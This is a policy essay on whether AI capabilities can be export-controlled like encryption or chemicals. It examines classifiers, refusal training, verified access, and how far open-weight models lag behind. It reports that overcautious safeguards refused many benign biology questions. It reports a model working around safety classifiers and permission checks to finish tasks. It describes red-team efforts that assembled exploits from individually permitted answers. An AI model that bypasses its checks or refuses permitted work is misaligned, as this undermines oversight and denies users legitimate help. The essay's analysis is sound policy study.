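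Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the American government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required companies to get a licence to export it. In practice they could export products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A machine that tries a billion keys a second would need about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, and more than two years to try every 56-bit key. Key length is therefore an excellent technical parameter, because it measures almost exactly what the government cared about, which was whether its agencies could break the code. No number used to describe an AI model measures its danger nearly as well.

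The controls still failed, mostly because software is easy to copy. The State Department let people export a book with encryption code printed in it but not a disk containing the same code. In their reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing encryption software, and that protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code of a well-known encryption method. The programmer, Phil Zimmermann, never faced charges. Foreign companies sold strong encryption products while American ones lost customers, and online shopping needed encryption that thieves couldn't break. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges held that requiring a licence to publish source code violated the First Amendment, but the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. In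 January 2000, before the rehearing, Commerce relaxed the rules to let companies export retail encryption products of any key length after a one-time review.

The restriction also made ordinary people less safe. Companies built versions of their software with weaker encryption keys for foreign customers, and websites kept supporting those keys for compatibility long after anyone needed them. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys.

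The encryption precedent is a strong argument against controls on published weights, which anyone can copy and a court might treat as speech, but a much weaker one against controls on a hosted model, where the developer keeps the only copy. Strong encryption at worst hid evidence of a crime, and it protected nearly everyone else, whereas an AI model might help someone with a pathogen. A government might reasonably tolerate a leaky control for longer to prevent that, provided the leak was slow.

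### Which features carry over to AI

| Feature of a control list | With chemicals | With an AI model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | Ink is allowed and mustard gas is not | A vaccine is allowed and a weapon is not | Yes |
| Check on the buyer | Name, address and end use | The same, for customers who want sensitive help | Yes for hosted models, no for published weights |
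| Report of suspicious orders | A strange quantity or an evasive buyer | A strange pattern of requests | Partly |
| Measurable item | A laboratory identifies the molecule | Testers estimate an ability and may miss it | No |
| Finite quantity | Inspectors can weigh the stock | Giving an answer uses up none of the model | No |
| Costly copying | Another tonne needs raw materials and a plant | Another copy needs a disk | No |
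| Separate items | An ink maker buys thiodiglycol without buying phosgene | One model contains every ability it has learned | No |

The purpose clause carries over to AI best because it depends on intended use rather than chemistry. The requirement that types and quantities fit the purpose also has a useful equivalent. A vaccine company has a reason to want detailed help with viruses and an advertising agency doesn't, so the agency's request would stand out as a bakery's large order of thiodiglycol would. However, a developer can learn very little from the size of a request, because one good answer from a model may be all an attacker needs, while a litre of thiodiglycol can't produce enough mustard gas for a battlefield.

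Reporting suspicious requests to the police would be hard for AI developers because they handle so many requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer handles 10 million conversations a day and ten of them are real attempts to make a weapon. Software that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would produce about 1,000 false reports a day. No police force could follow them all up. The developer would first need people to review the flagged conversations and look at how accounts behave over weeks. That means reading some customers' conversations, which is more intrusive than noticing a large purchase of nitric acid.

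Copying undermines most of what inspectors do. If someone steals a tonne of thiodiglycol, a tonne is missing from the warehouse. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours and leave the developer's copy unchanged. A developer that hosts its model is in a position similar to a chemical maker's, because customers receive the model's answers but not the means of producing more. This holds only while the weights stay secret.

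The last row of the table matters most for how much a restriction covers. A control on thiodiglycol doesn't affect a chemical company's other products. But if a government lists an ability and controls any model that has it, the licence also covers the model's unrelated uses, such as giving tax advice or recipes.

Chemical law exempts weak mixtures, so a harmless product can contain a dangerous ingredient. Copying this exemption directly would give the wrong answer for AI. Virology might be a tiny fraction of the knowledge in a model, but a user who asks the right question gets that knowledge at full strength. A weak mixture is safe because the chemical is difficult to recover. Under the treaty, members are to consider the ease of recovery, and the European regulation exempts complex products for the same reason. The equivalent test for an AI model is how hard it is to extract the dangerous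 help. A hosted model whose filter resists weeks of expert effort would be like thiodiglycol in dried ink. The same model with its weights published would be like the pure chemical, because anyone with modest resources could train the refusals away.

### What an entry for an AI ability would have to specify

Wording that works for laboratory research can be far too broad for AI. American biosecurity advisers listed seven categories of experiment that deserve extra scrutiny, including work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful. Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted all seven to language models. Their version of that category covers malicious uses such as persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and better cyberattacks, so nearly every capable model would fall into it.

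A usable entry would have to be much narrower and settle at least six matters.

1. The task and the person doing it. "Virology" is a subject. "Helps someone with a biology degree to produce a pathogen on the official list" is an ability that somebody can test.
2. The baseline. The entry should count only what the model adds to textbooks, search engines and tools already on sale. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion of publicly available information does part of this work.
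3. The test. Someone has to decide who runs it, which tools the model may use, how hard the testers try to get round its refusals, and what happens if the result is unclear. A chemist can say whether a drum contains thiodiglycol, but a trial of 153 novices was too small to detect even a doubling of a low success rate.
4. The form of access. Published weights, an unfiltered hosted model and a filtered one expose the public to different degrees, so the entry might set a level of difficulty above which the filtered version is exempt.
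5. The permitted users and purposes, with the records and reports that the developer owes in return.
6. The condition for removal. The January 2025 rule had a good one, which was to drop any model that the best published models had overtaken.

The third item is the hardest. If testing is expensive and gives uncertain results, legislators will be tempted to go back to counting computing operations, which are easier to check. A sensible compromise would use a computing threshold to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide whether the entry applies.

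A detailed entry could also help an attacker. The name of a chemical reveals little that a chemist doesn't know, but a public description of the exact step where novices fail but could succeed with a model's help would show an attacker what to ask. Officials would probably have to publish a general description and keep the test confidential. That would make it harder for companies to predict whether a new model falls under the entry, and for outsiders to challenge an entry that is too broad.

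## Confining precaution to hazardous domains within a model

Developers have tried to restrict a model's help with pathogens or hacking without restricting its tax advice. The main example is Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos when its safeguards aren't triggered. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that controls on a model will be either too restrictive or ineffective.

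### Drawing the line inside a domain

Most of virology is harmless, so a developer first has to decide which part to restrict. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) propose three tiers in *BioTIER*. The narrowest covers subjects such as how to obtain dangerous live pathogens, which they would withhold from all general users. The second covers research with both medical value and potential for misuse, such as general methods of engineering viruses, which they would open to verified scientists. They would leave everything else in biology open to everyone, including simple questions about risky subjects. They think the narrowest tier is a tiny share of biological knowledge, but they concede that the boundary around it is currently a gradient.

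For hacking, Anthropic published four classes of request in July 2026, along with what Fable 5's safeguards should do with each.

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Blocks all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Blocks it until Anthropic has better ways to identify trustworthy users |
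| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allows much of it but blocks a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, installing repairs | Allows it, apart from mistakes |

The blocking in the third row is deliberate, and Anthropic calls it a safety margin. A request about security has to look clearly safe to get through. A wider margin stops more attackers but also blocks more defenders. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin wider than any earlier model's.

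### Taking the knowledge out

A developer can filter documents on the hazardous subject out of the training data, as Marshall and colleagues recommend for their narrowest tier. The model then has less to reveal, however someone asks, and the protection remains if the developer publishes the weights. But filtering also withholds the knowledge from researchers whom the developer would have trusted with it. It may also miss abilities that a model builds from related subjects. Anthropic's models, for example, predicted how virus shells assemble without explicit training for the task.

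Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model by adjusting its weights until it does badly on the chosen subject and about as well as before on everything else. Researchers often use WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written questions, as the target. A low score afterwards shows that the model no longer answers those questions correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because further training might bring it back.

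The largest developers don't seem to rely on either method to separate their public models from their restricted ones. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so any capability a vetted customer can use in Mythos is also present in Fable. The figures these companies publish therefore mostly concern controls on how the model handles requests.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers also train a model on many examples of requests to decline and requests to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 includes tests without the additional production safeguards, which give an idea of how much this training achieves by itself. The model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. On Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing instructions to every conversation, it responded harmlessly to 99.5% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of benign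 ones.

These results are good, but the cases were fairly easy because most of the test requests were clearly harmful or clearly benign. The requests covered 16 policy areas, including self-harm and illegal drugs. Anthropic's reviewers found that in longer conversations the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The overview also claims that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones, but gives no figures for either claim.

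### Classifiers on requests and answers

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers trained classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage design that uses less compute. A probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, checks every exchange, and a stronger classifier examines only those the probe flags. If the stronger classifier added 23.7% to the compute for a request but ran on an assumed 2% of requests, it would add about 0.5% to the total, plus the small amount the probe uses. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards use the same design.

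Outside testers have found these safeguards hard to bypass. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to put 200 harmful or dual-use questions about hacking to Fable 5.1 and got useful information on two, both dual-use. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. However, Anthropic hired the testers and published the results, and a determined criminal can spend more time on an attack than a contractor.

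The best independent evidence on overblocking comes from biology. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the three tiers, wrote 398 high-risk prompts that a model should refuse to general users and 144 benign ones that it should answer. SecureBio repeats the test regularly and reports the results in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). The table adds the results for Beam, another language model, from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

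| Model | Date in 2026 | High-risk prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 November | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October | 88.5% | 97% to 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early November | About 80% | 97% to 99% |
| Beam | November | 64.6% | 97.2% |

Opus 5.5 has safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's, according to Anthropic. In October, Opus 5.5 refused nearly two thirds of questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask. Many of those questions are deliberately close to the boundary, so an ordinary user would get far fewer refusals. Still, Grok 4.7 answered almost all of the same questions while refusing at least four fifths of the high-risk prompts.

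Within a week, Opus 5.5 began answering 19 percentage points more of the benign questions while refusing almost exactly as many of the dangerous ones as before. SecureBio attributes the change to the blocks that Anthropic applies outside the model. Developers evidently don't always have to give up protection to reduce overblocking, at least when they start from a very cautious setting.

The combined refusal score also doesn't show how Beam's refusals are split between the two tiers. The narrowest tier supplies 249 of the 398 high-risk prompts, so a model that refused all of those and answered every question in the second tier would score 62.6%, close to Beam's result. Beam's refusals might therefore fall almost entirely on the most dangerous requests, or Beam might have answered many of them.

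### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

When Fable passes a request to a less capable Claude model, the user loses only the difference in capability. Anthropic found that the classifiers that trigger this switch fired consistently in its hacking tests, so Fable 5.1 performed nearly the same as Claude Opus 4.8, the model that takes over. If that holds outside the tests, an attacker gains almost nothing by choosing Fable over Opus 4.8.

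*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports how the switch affected performance on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted. The combined rate was 22.0%. If that is a simple average over all tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them and lowered the total by less than one point. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

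Fable 5's score fell much further on a test of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. That drop is probably too large to come only from using a slightly weaker model, and some tools did return an error instead of a substitute answer, as an anonymous tester found in Claude Code. seconds0.pages.dev's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 academic questions, including all 15 in school biology, one of which was about natural selection among giraffes. It blocked none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics or the 15 in computer security. The sample is small, and Anthropic has since changed the filter.

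Security specialists complained at launch too. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, saying that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post." Anthropic has since let general users search source code for flaws, but it still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which users receive software. It reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't.

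Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the latest figures, which come from Anthropic's early testing. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with reductions of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic calls the new safeguards equally robust. It also now sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5, while flagged hacking requests still go to the older Opus 4.8, so a biologist loses less from each block. But Fable still blocks most biology research tasks, and the percentages don't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

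### Verified access for professionals

Some people need help that a public safeguard blocks, and a company can check who they are and relax safeguards for them one domain at a time. In June, for example, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists but leave the cyber ones in place. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

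OpenAI similarly restricts GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability it rates as Critical, the highest level in its safety framework. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. At launch, it helped the public with defensive work such as security code review but blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to open advanced security work first to a group of testers and then to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

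In biology OpenAI has gone further and released a separate product. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as Astra and differs only in the limits on its answers and in who can use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and answered 63.3% correctly, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly. The 15-point gap is a rare direct measure of how much a public safeguard holds back, though much of that loss is intended because the questions concern hazardous knowledge.

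OpenAI's customers must show a legitimate scientific mission, a credible use and control over who logs in. Qualified people must review the model's output before it informs an experiment. Moderna, which used an earlier version of the model, can manage these conditions, but a student or an independent researcher would find them much harder to meet. The conditions also don't rule out misuse, because an approved organisation can employ a dishonest person or lose a password.

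Anthropic offers a partial remedy for companies outside its cyber programme. Any customer on its Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, which runs Mythos on the customer's code, finds flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. The customer benefits from the restricted ability but can't freely choose its targets. A hospital, for example, could get its software checked without anyone having to decide whether to trust each member of its IT staff with a hacking tool.

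### Ten million requests a day

The earlier example of reports to the police assumed ten million conversations a day, ten real attempts to make a weapon, and software that caught nine of them. If each conversation counts as one request, and the 0.38% error rate measured in the 2025 study replaces the invented one, the filter blocks about 38,000 harmless requests a day, or roughly 4,200 for every dangerous one it blocks. The sample contained only 19 extra refusals, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23% to 0.59%.

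| Share of harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per day | Harmless requests blocked per dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.038% (ten times better than the 2025 study) | 3,800 | 420 |
| 0.38% (the 2025 study) | 38,000 | 4,200 |
| 5% (the ceiling that Anthropic gave for sessions at Fable 5's launch) | 500,000 | 56,000 |
| 100% (withdrawing the model) | 10 million | 1 million |

Whether 4,200 wrongly blocked requests are too many for each dangerous one stopped depends on what each mistake costs. If each wrongly blocked request costs its user $1, the filter costs users about $4,200 for each dangerous request stopped. If one in a million dangerous requests would otherwise lead to a disaster costing $10 billion, stopping one is worth $10,000, so the filter is worth having. At a 5% error rate, the cost rises to $56,000 and the filter does more harm than good. But if a weaker model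 answers the flagged requests well enough that each mistake costs only 10 cents, the cost falls to $5,600 and the filter is worthwhile even at that error rate. These dollar figures are invented and leave out the cost of running the filter.

The number of dangerous requests matters as much as the error rate. There are presumably many more criminals who want to break into computers than people who want to make a biological weapon. If 10,000 of the ten million requests were malicious hacking and the filter caught nine in ten of them, it would block about four harmless requests for each malicious one.

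The mistakes also fall unevenly. If research biology made up 1% of requests, and all 38,000 mistakes fell there, the filter would wrongly block 38% of biologists' requests and none of anyone else's. The overall error rate would still be below 1 in 200. A rule on overblocking should therefore require developers to report error rates for each profession or subject as well as for the whole service.

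### Where the controls leak

Searching compiled programs for flaws takes the same knowledge whether the aim is defence or attack. Anthropic blocks these searches because attackers use them more than defenders do, though it acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for them. A hospital that buys medical equipment, for instance, rarely gets the source code, so its security staff would have to inspect the compiled version.

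Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. The testers never got a complete working attack from Fable alone. In four sessions they produced one by combining answers that Anthropic's policy permits with work by a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. That is plausible for old and well-documented flaws, but the company doesn't present it as a measured result.

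This result resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, in which the harmful plan exists only outside the model. A developer can reduce the problem by examining multiple conversations together. Since June, Anthropic has kept all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Customers lose some privacy as a result, and Anthropic still can't see what a person does with another company's model. Marshall and colleagues therefore want developers to adopt a common minimum standard for refusals, so that people can't get from one model what another withholds.

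A filter designed to stop malicious users may also have to stop the model itself from bypassing it. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses.

Published weights are a much bigger gap, because a downloaded copy comes without classifiers, routing or identity checks, and its holder can retrain it. Many open-weight models also refuse little even before retraining. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher asking several models how a laboratory technique removes human cells from patient samples so that doctors can identify the microbes. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and the expert who wrote the question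 marked two of the open models above Opus 5. The test used one harmless question and one marker, so it doesn't indicate how those models would respond to a dangerous question, but it does show that a biologist whom Anthropic blocks can easily go elsewhere.

### Are the controls too restrictive or ineffective?

The evidence is against Narayanan and Kapoor's dilemma for a whole model. Most people who use Fable 5 for contracts, essays or recipes never encounter its safeguards, and the testers who tried to get hacking help from Fable 5.1 mostly failed. For each dangerous request blocked, a ban would have blocked about 240 times as many harmless ones as the 2025 filter in the example above.

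The dilemma describes research biology more accurately. The strictest safeguards in SecureBio's table stop almost all the dangerous questions but also refuse more than two fifths of the benign ones, while the more permissive models let through a fifth or more of the high-risk ones. Verified access eases this trade-off for scientists in approved organisations but does little for others. Opus 5.5's rapid improvement suggests that part of the problem is unfinished engineering. The rest comes from questions that a vaccine researcher and an attacker would ask in the same words, which even a better classifier can't separate without information about who is asking.

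The evidence on how well safeguards work is weaker than the evidence on overblocking, because nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard prevented. Safeguards also change after launch. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk prompts rose from 46% to 74% between two runs, while Grok 4.7's fell by about eight points in a month. A regulator who tested either model once could have approved or rejected it based on figures that were soon out of date.

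A better test would compare three groups of skilled testers on harmless stand-in tasks. The first group would use the filtered model, the second the same model without filters, and the third only a weaker model and a search engine. Each group would have weeks to work and could combine any tools it liked. The safeguard would be effective if the first group got no further than the third, and would have failed if the first group got nearly as far as the second. Over the same weeks, the developer would report how often the same filter blocked working biologists and security staff. The dilemma would hold for biology if every filter setting that held the first group to the third's level also blocked a large share of biologists' ordinary work.

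## How much time a restriction on a model buys

If Claude refuses a biologist's question, the biologist can ask an open-weight model instead, and so can someone planning an attack. A restriction on a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, limits access to a dangerous ability only until someone publishes the weights of a model that also has it. The restriction might well be worth the ordinary uses it blocks if that took ten years, but if it takes four months, the case for it depends on what defenders can do in that time.

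### The measured lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. A previous Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

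The four-month figure comes from a generous test. The researchers resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also thinks its figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

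*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

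AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching them, and the testers could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. They also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The results don't carry over to biology. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, got similar figures for GLM-5.2, finding that it performed about as well as a closed model from February on hacking and one from December 2025 overall.

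A bigger uncertainty is whether the lag will last. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its figures can't be used to predict how soon open models will repeat them. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at building exploits. Those are Z.ai's own numbers, and they may overstate how well GLM-5.3 compares with Fable, which passes many hacking requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking in October. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint AISI and CAISI test but remained far behind the best American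 models. Four to seven months is a fair summary of the lag, and the upper end looks more likely for the hardest kinds of attack.

### Falling costs and a rule that keeps widening

The economist Robin Hanson thinks regulators face difficulties beyond the lag. In a September 2026 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. Each year, more countries and companies can therefore afford to make, buy or rent a model of any given power, and a rule controlling models of that power has to cover all of them. Regulators might begin with specialised chips and data centres, but they would soon have to watch other hardware. Because no clear line separates AI from other software, Hanson fears that they would end up overseeing most computing.

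In October, Epoch reported using GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. If the cost fell at Hanson's middle rate, the same attack would cost about $10 two years later, and at his slowest rate about $110.

His figure covers the cost of answering questions with a model but not the cost of training one. This weakens the argument against rules on developers, since fewer people can train a model than run one. The training cost matters little once a model's weights are published, because whoever downloads them doesn't have to pay it. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year.

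In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner separates rules aimed at the frontier from rules aimed at a fixed capability, a distinction that limits how far the argument reaches. Someone who wants to know how close companies are to superhuman AI only has to watch the few largest systems, but someone who wants to stop novices from making smallpox has to restrict every system that can help them, however old or small. Toner compares the second task to nuclear inspections in a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

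Hanson adds that even a frontier rule would come to cover more developers if it held the leaders back, because others would catch up with them. But his argument only counts against rules that are meant to last, since a restriction that ends after four months doesn't have time to widen.

### Two readings of the same months

In their reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that frontier abilities are ahead of publicly available ones by "at most a few months, not years". This is one reason they prefer resilience to lasting control. According to an Economist editorial reprinted by Mint, obstacles to China's laboratories likewise gain "months, or a year at most". The editorial favours an evaluation period, then staged release starting with trusted institutions.

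Toner also rejects indefinite nonproliferation, which she expects to be ineffective and invasive. But she calls the months between a frontier model and its widely available equivalent an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Hospitals and power companies can rework their security, and governments can stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work of this kind to complement changes to what the models can do.

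Toner names two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of a dangerous ability, and the other is to forecast the ability sooner, for instance through trials of how much a model helps novices, so that defenders start earlier. Better forecasts don't restrict customers, and the delay she has in mind need not restrict them much, because it applies mainly to published weights. A company can offer everyone a hosted model with filters while defenders prepare for an unfiltered equivalent.

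Withholding the whole model deprives the public of far more, and if governments did it every time, the loss would never end. If the public had to wait for each closed model until open models caught up, people would always be using AI about eight points lower on Epoch's index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That is a lot to give up for a head start, and Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is strongest against a policy like this. They could accept a single staged release, and on that their view is close to Toner's.

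Toner acknowledges that the buffer might be too short if several threats arrived at once, and she does not offer it as an answer to loss of control. It also suits some defences better than others, since a few months is long enough to buy masks but not to develop the universal flu vaccine on her list.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a test of this idea. In April, Anthropic (2026) listed Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. The project began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June.

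By 22 May the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla counted 423 security fixes in all of April, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

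Mozilla employs people to repair its own code, but much of the internet runs on free software that volunteers maintain, and repairs to that software fell far behind the reports of flaws. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and by 22 May had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

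By 2 November Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 possible flaws and marked 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a staggering failure, but the ratio of fixed to possible flaws exaggerates it. By October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The ledger also misses some repairs, since VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, and it leaves out what the partners fixed in their own products.

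Even so, after duplicates and withdrawn reports were removed, 4,866 flaws were still waiting for maintainers to fix them. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer tool, assessed 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws. Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic won't release the details that would let outsiders check its claims.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had overstated the danger. But the count could also be low because the flaws were fixed before attackers could exploit them.

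### A bank and a hospital

The example below adds the time an organisation takes to install a repair. The two weeks for writing the repair are Anthropic's average, and the installation times are assumptions. The bank has a security team, while the hospital has one contractor and can't update some of its equipment until the manufacturer approves the update.

| | Large bank | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
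| Software maker writes the repair | 14 days | 14 days |
| Organisation tests and installs it | 30 days | 120 days |
| Total | 44 days | 134 days |
| Flaws repaired in time if open models lag by 4 months (120 days) | Those confirmed in the first 76 days | None |
| Flaws repaired in time if they lag by 7 months (210 days) | Those confirmed in the first 166 days | Those confirmed in the first 76 days |

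With a four-month lag, the hospital is two weeks late even for a flaw confirmed on the first day. The bank does well, although it would still be exposed to any flaw found in the last six weeks of the lag. The difference between the low and high estimates of the lag therefore matters much more to the hospital than to the bank.

Cutting the hospital's installation time by 60 days would help it as much as holding the model back for 60 more days, without delaying the model's other users. Somebody would have to pay for more staff and for quicker approvals from equipment makers, but that expense wouldn't grow with the number of people who use the model for letters and tax returns.

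The table also overstates the restriction's benefit, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw is. Epoch's attacks on Firefox started from fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. If attackers can do the same with the hospital's software, the hospital is in danger from day 14, when the repair comes out, until day 134. They would need only an open model that already exists, so restricting a stronger one would not protect the hospital during that time. Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for months after a fix to protect people who update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

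The hospital's best use of the four months may therefore be work that doesn't depend on any single repair. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and full activity logs. If the contractor could put these in place within two months, four months would be long enough. Defenders also benefit once open models catch up. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, though a critic it quotes thinks attackers still move faster.

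### What to measure

The number of flaws found says little about whether the months were well spent. Four other measurements would say more.

- The date on which an open-weight model first does what the restricted one could do. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, so an open model that completed both would mark the end of that buffer better than an average across benchmarks.
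- The share of hospitals, water companies and small agencies that had installed the repairs and basic protections by that date.
- How much the restricted model added to what defenders could do anyway. Companies used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, so some of the benefit didn't depend on access to Mythos Preview.
- The number of successful attacks before and after the open model appeared.

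If most of the slow defenders were ready in time, Toner's reading would be right for hacking, and a short restriction would have been justified. If the hospitals had made no progress since April, it might be because four months is too short for them, or only because nobody paid for the work. A government could find out which by funding a random sample of small hospitals at the start of the next staged release and comparing them with the rest. If the funded hospitals finished within the lag, a delay would be worthwhile whenever it came with funding. If they couldn't, Kapoor and Narayanan would be right that the months alone don't justify the restriction, at least for the organisations that most need protecting.
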